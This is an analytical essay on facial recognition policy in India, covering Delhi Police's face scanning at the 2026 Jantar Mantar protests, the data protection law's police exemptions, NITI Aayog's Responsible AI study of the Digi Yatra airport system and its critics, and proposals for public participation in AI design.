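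Jauhar and Vipra (2022), in *Addressing Constitutional Challenges in Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, called the petition India's first constitutional challenge to facial recognition and expected it to set a benchmark for other states. The petition relied on the *Puttaswamy* test and on the argument that inaccurate results also violated the right to equality. Jauhar and Vipra thought it should have raised the evidence-law problem and India's commitments to responsible AI, though they conceded that the commitments weren't a constitutional argument. They also noted that the petition sought a declaration that the use was unconstitutional because no statute governed it, a claim the state could weaken by passing even a poor statute.

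The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 does little to restrain police, as Jauhar predicted in 2021 when he warned that the draft bill's exemptions would probably prevent meaningful regulation. Section 17 exempts data processing done to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences from most of the Act. For such processing, police need not give notice or obtain consent, and people have no right under the Act to see or erase their data, though police must still take reasonable security precautions. The central government can also exempt whole agencies on grounds such as public order. Under the rules issued in November 2025, most of the Act's duties were to begin only in May 2027.

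### The police case and the 2026 Delhi protests

Delhi Police defended facial recognition after student protests in July 2026 at Jantar Mantar, the capital's best-known protest site. A group called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) led the protests over alleged irregularities in NEET, the medical school entrance exam. After clashes on 20 July, police placed four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits. The Week (2026) reported that police called the system "a strong deterrent" to people who might misuse the protest.

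In August they told the Supreme Court that the measure was "legitimate and proportionate", Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said the system looked only for people with records of serious offences and did not keep profiles of everyone present. Between 20 and 26 July it had identified 2,873 people with criminal records, 92 of whom were linked to more than ten cases each. Mehrotra (2026), in *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site*, cites police sources as saying the cameras didn't use Aadhaar records.

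Preventing violence at a protest is a legitimate aim, and finding a fugitive is useful. One senior officer called the technology "a game-changer" in The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*, which reports that a single camera van identified 407 people with criminal histories in part of one year. Local police check each alert. In about 2021, officers told The Hindu that their software could "marginally narrow down suspects at best", so police evidently think it has improved.

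The claim of narrow targeting is harder to accept, because the software has to scan a protester's face and compare it with the database to learn that the protester isn't in it. Police may well discard the scan afterwards, but they have still searched everyone who walked past. NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters* reports, citing sources, that 989 of the 2,873 people identified, about a third, had serious criminal records, which is odd if the database holds only serious cases. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* explains that a match doesn't mean that the person committed an offence at the protest or that a court had ever convicted them.

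Police now have a stronger legal basis for collecting and keeping biometrics than when Jauhar wrote. They told the court that they hold the biometrics in line with statutory provisions. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 lets them take photographs and iris scans from people they arrest, and the NCRB may keep these for 75 years. But permission to store a suspect's face doesn't allow police to scan a crowd for it, so Jauhar's first objection still applies to scanning.

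Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) supports his warning about errors. It reported in September that at least 25 of the 2,873 people were in jail at the time, so they weren't at Jantar Mantar. The software may have picked lookalikes, or a photograph in a police file may have had the wrong name attached.

Twenty-five is under 1 per cent of the total, but it isn't the error rate, because jail records reveal a false match only when it names a prisoner. If 5 per cent of the people in the database were in jail that week, and a false match was as likely to name them as anyone else, there would have been about 500 false matches, or one in six of the total. If 20 per cent were in jail, there would have been about 125.

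Police say officers verify a match in the field before acting on it, according to the OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest*. That should protect people from wrongful arrest if officers do it properly. But police had already told the Supreme Court that 2,873 people had been "identified", a count that still included the prisoners.

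## Responsible AI in public services: airport face checks and public participation

Airports are an easier case for facial recognition than protests, because a passenger can sign up for a face check or show documents to a guard instead. NITI Aayog chose an airport system as the first test of its responsible AI principles, and Vidhi carried out the study. Jauhar later co-wrote two papers on giving the public a say in how AI systems are built.

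### The seven principles

NITI Aayog published its principles in February 2021:

1. Safety and reliability
2. Equality
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination
4. Privacy and security
5. Transparency
6. Accountability
7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values

The seventh is the vaguest. In the airport study it covers profiling and other uses of AI that violate fundamental rights.

NITI Aayog bases all seven on "constitutional morality", an idea from Indian case law. Roughly, it means the constitution's values, such as liberty and equality, outrank prevailing social opinion. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2018 when it decriminalised gay sex. Applied to AI, it means a popular and efficient system can still be unacceptable because of how it treats a minority.

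*Recommendations and Suggestions on the NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* (Singh, Kansra and colleagues, 2022), by a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in New Delhi, objects that NITI Aayog never defined constitutional morality or showed how the seven principles follow from it. The group would add a right to a remedy and a rule that the executive may not interfere with people's liberties without a valid law. That rule is close to Jauhar's main objection to police face scanning, so its absence from the seven principles is odd.

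### Three versions of one study

Digi Yatra lets passengers pass through airport checkpoints by showing their faces. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022), a draft discussion paper, assesses it against the seven principles. The draft names Vidhi as "knowledge partner" and thanks Jauhar, Jai Vipra, Dhruv Somayajula and Trishee Goyal. It also credits two NITI Aayog staff with contributing to the writing, and several ministries with comments.

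NITI Aayog's white paper *Responsible AI for All* followed in June 2023, and its research paper of the same title in April 2024. Both carry a notice that NITI Aayog paid for the study and that Vidhi is fully responsible for its findings. Yet both are presented as the third paper in NITI Aayog's own series, so the government can either cite the study or disown it.

NITI Aayog also had a stake in the result of the assessment it was paying for, because it had helped to create the project. In 2021 the Digi Yatra Foundation, the not-for-profit company behind the system, asked NITI Aayog to find a start-up to build the software. NITI Aayog set up an expert committee and ran a competition to choose one.

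The white paper was weaker than the draft on the state's own duties. In 2022 the recommendations included a data protection law that would bind state agencies, including the police, and protect biometric data as sensitive. They also included a requirement that governments apply the Supreme Court's four-part test of proportionality. By June 2023 the call for a law had been replaced by a single line saying that the IT ministry was working on a data protection framework, and the four-part test was no longer in the recommendations. The later versions also dropped the words "through covert means" from the draft's description of how cameras can capture faces. None of the versions includes a reason for the edits, so it isn't clear whether Vidhi or NITI Aayog wanted them.

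However, the white paper added a statement that nobody had yet assessed in depth whether Digi Yatra improved service, and a call for rules on who is liable when facial recognition causes harm. The final version was out of date when it appeared in April 2024. It still listed Digi Yatra at three airports, when more than a dozen had it, and treated the data protection law as unfinished, eight months after Parliament had passed it.

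### A passenger's data from enrolment to deletion

A passenger enrols through an app, which checks their identity against Aadhaar and creates an encrypted wallet on their phone. Before a flight, they share their travel credential with the airport. Cameras at the checkpoints then verify that the passenger's face matches that of the person who enrolled (a 1:1 check).

The study found something to fix at every step:

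| Step | Digi Yatra's policy | What the study asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | A "head of the family" could apparently consent for other adults | Explicit consent from each adult (equality), and notices in English and a local language (inclusivity) |
| Storage | The travel credential stays on the passenger's phone | Written procedures for handling personal data (privacy), and clarity about who audits security (transparency) |
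| Face checks | Readers follow an international image standard, and staff check documents if the technology fails | Standards on bias and error (safety), a published likelihood of errors (transparency), and a permanent manual option (inclusivity) |
| Sharing | Businesses such as cab operators may receive data with consent, and government agencies may receive it under "protocols" | Opt-in consent that passengers can withdraw (privacy), and agency protocols that pass the *Puttaswamy* test (human values) |
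| Deletion | The airport deletes facial data 24 hours after departure, but can change this setting for security reasons | Time limits for every type of data, and a written list of exceptions (privacy) |
| Complaints | A channel for complaints about airlines and travel agents | A complaints process for Digi Yatra itself, with a right of appeal (accountability) |

The biggest weakness is that a security agency can copy the passenger's face data during the journey and still have it after the airport deletes its own copy on time. Storing the credential on the phone protects it only until the passenger shares it. The passenger agreed to the use of their data for boarding, but the policy allows sharing with security agencies without asking them again.

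The study noted this problem and suggested that an ethics committee draft the sharing protocols. A committee could write sensible limits, but *Puttaswamy* requires a law, which a committee can't enact.

The evidence on accuracy was also thin. NITI Aayog's competition gave entrants 11,157 images of 1,000 people, many of them disguised, to train and test their software. If a community made up 5 per cent of those people, the images would include only 50 of its members. Software that failed for one in 50 members of that community might fail for one person in the test, or for none. The test could help rank the entrants, but it couldn't show whether the winner worked equally well for everyone who flies.

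### Voluntary use and efficiency

The study also makes recommendations for facial recognition across the public and private sectors. The two strongest are that its use should always be voluntary and that greater efficiency alone shouldn't justify it. Public bodies should describe the problem they want to solve before they ask suppliers for AI, and should publish error rates for different groups. Software should give no answer when its confidence falls below a set level. An ombudsman should hear complaints, and an expert committee should report each year on what the state has bought and how it uses it.

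The efficiency rule poses a problem for Digi Yatra, because its claimed benefits of shorter queues, smoother travel and lower costs are all gains in efficiency. The only other claimed benefit is a lower risk of infection from contactless travel. The study doesn't address this problem, and presumably relies on consent for the rest of the justification.

So it matters whether passengers really consent. In early 2024, passengers complained in the press that airport staff had photographed and enrolled them at the entrance without explaining why. The final version doesn't mention these complaints. Even without such pressure, passengers have less of a real choice if the airport moves staff away from the manual option and the queue grows.

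Taken literally, the voluntary rule would also end police scanning of crowds, since nobody in a crowd has agreed to a search. The study does not draw that conclusion. It also exempts "time sensitive surveillance" from its transparency rule when the authorities need to defuse a law-and-order situation, an exception Delhi Police could have cited at Jantar Mantar.

### What the critics wanted

The Internet Freedom Foundation thought the draft should have examined police use of facial recognition instead of airport face checks. Jain's *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper* summarises the reply, which the foundation wrote with Anupam Guha of IIT Bombay. The foundation had counted at least 29 police facial recognition projects and wanted the paper to recommend banning them all. It argued that a data protection law wouldn't make police use safe, because the institutions are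 flawed and the harm to a wrongly accused person may be irreversible.

The foundation was also sceptical of "explainable" facial recognition, in which the software shows which parts of a face led to a match. Such an explanation may help researchers, but it does little for someone police have already arrested by mistake. The foundation also wanted a ban on emotion recognition, arguing that faces don't reveal feelings consistently.

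Jain points out that the draft study relied on version 7.5 of the Digi Yatra policy, while official websites offered the public only version 5.2, from 2018. This undercuts the study's praise of Digi Yatra's openness as an example to other projects. The final study still cites version 7.5 and keeps the praise.

The foundation's argument about delays is rougher. The foundation took a day when Bengaluru airport handled 94,330 travellers, assumed that the software fails for 2 per cent of them, and concluded that about 1,886 people a day would have trouble. That assumes everyone uses Digi Yatra, so the figure is too high for a voluntary scheme, but it also counts only one check per person. With five checks and independent errors, about 9.6 per cent of users (1 − 0.98^5) would fail at least once. But failures would probably cluster among people with poor enrolment photographs, so fewer passengers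 would be affected and each would fail more often.

The JNU group wanted a moratorium on all facial recognition until a statute authorised it, and on police use until the technology was 100 per cent accurate. That would amount to a permanent ban for the police, since software that works on probabilities will always make some errors. The group was more persuasive on consent. Singh and colleagues argue that people can't judge what might later happen to their data, so whoever collects it should also have a duty to ensure that no harm results. They would class Digi Yatra as a commercial use, separate from public services and policing. Its ownership supports that, since private airport companies hold most of the foundation's shares and the state airports authority holds about a quarter.

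The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, broadly supported the draft. It wanted different rules for 1:1 and 1:n systems, guidelines with accuracy thresholds, and "sandboxes" in which a regulator could watch trials. It also pointed out that the draft did not discuss the risks to children, although some states were using the technology to find missing minors.

The later versions met few of these demands. They improved most clearly on remedies. The white paper raised the issue of liability, and the final version added that people might need compensation for financial loss. The final version's recommendations still contain no moratorium, no ban on police use or emotion recognition, and no separate protection for children. It also moved further from its critics' position on policing by dropping the draft's request for a data law that would bind the police.

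Digi Yatra had reached 24 airports by the end of 2024, but its legal position in 2026 is much as the study described it. Until May 2027, the main rules on its data are still those from 2011, which treat biometrics as sensitive. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act will then replace them, and it has no special category for biometrics. The change will also remove a provision that lets people claim compensation from a company whose careless security causes them loss. Under the new Act, a company can face a large fine, but the money goes to the government.

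### Giving affected people a say

The timing of the Digi Yatra consultation left the public little influence over the system itself. NITI Aayog accepted comments on its draft until 30 November 2022, and the aviation minister launched Digi Yatra at Delhi, Bengaluru and Varanasi airports the next day.

In his two 2024 papers with Ravindran of IIT Madras, Jauhar calls for involving stakeholders much earlier. They define participation as including stakeholders in the actual decisions throughout a system's life. The paper setting out principles begins with the complaint that people affected by AI have little or no say in how it is developed. It describes the life cycle of an AI system, proposes criteria for identifying the relevant stakeholders, and matches those stakeholders to stages of the cycle.

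The matching makes sense because people know different things. A passenger who uses a wheelchair could tell an airport system's designers where a camera needs to be. Security officers could explain during testing what happens when a queue builds up behind a failed match, and rejected passengers would have the most to contribute after launch. People who never enrol matter too because, according to the Digi Yatra study, facial recognition can mistake a user for someone who never joined but whose picture is in the database.

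Combining their views is harder, and the result can depend on the method. Suppose a city consults 100 people about face scanning. Ninety expect a small benefit, worth 1 point each, and ten expect to be stopped often, a loss of 5 points each. The system wins a vote by 90 to 10. It also passes if the points are added up, because the total benefit is 90 and the total harm is 50. It fails under a rule that protects whoever is worst off. Constitutional morality supports the last rule, or at least limits that a majority can't vote away.

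The second paper applies the approach to police facial recognition and to large language models in healthcare. It covers facial recognition because the technology is contentious and its effects are well documented, and language models because they are newer and less explored. The case studies illustrate how participation might work in each field, but they are weaker evidence that it produces better systems. Showing that would require comparing similar projects with and without participation.

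The papers argue for participation on practical grounds, because affected people supply detailed information that developers lack, which improves the system. This is plausible for healthcare, where a nurse may know that patients describe chest pain in words that were not in the model's training data. The papers also argue on principle that people deserve a voice in decisions that affect them, and add that engagement can build trust and "buy-in".

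Critics worry that consultation can lend approval to a system that nobody should build. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing". The practical argument for consultation does not resolve this worry, because better information may only make a harmful system work better. If protesters helped police reduce false matches, police would stop fewer innocent people but track everyone else more effectively.

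The principled argument is stronger, but only if the people consulted can refuse. "Buy-in" is a troubling goal here, since it assumes that the system will go ahead. Consultation in India had real power in 2013, when the Supreme Court sent a proposed bauxite mine in Odisha's Niyamgiri hills to village councils. All twelve councils rejected it, and the government refused permission. An equivalent process for police cameras would first ask the affected neighbourhoods whether to buy them, and ask about thresholds and signs only if they agreed. Even then, a majority could approve a system that mainly harms a few, so residents' consent couldn't replace a law and a court's review.

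Ravindran later chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry released in November 2025. Their seven principles include "People First" and "Innovation over Restraint", a phrase that also appears in the draft court AI regulations. The guidelines favour existing laws and voluntary measures over a new AI statute for now. They call for ways to report harm and complain about it, but they don't give affected communities the power to stop a system before it starts.
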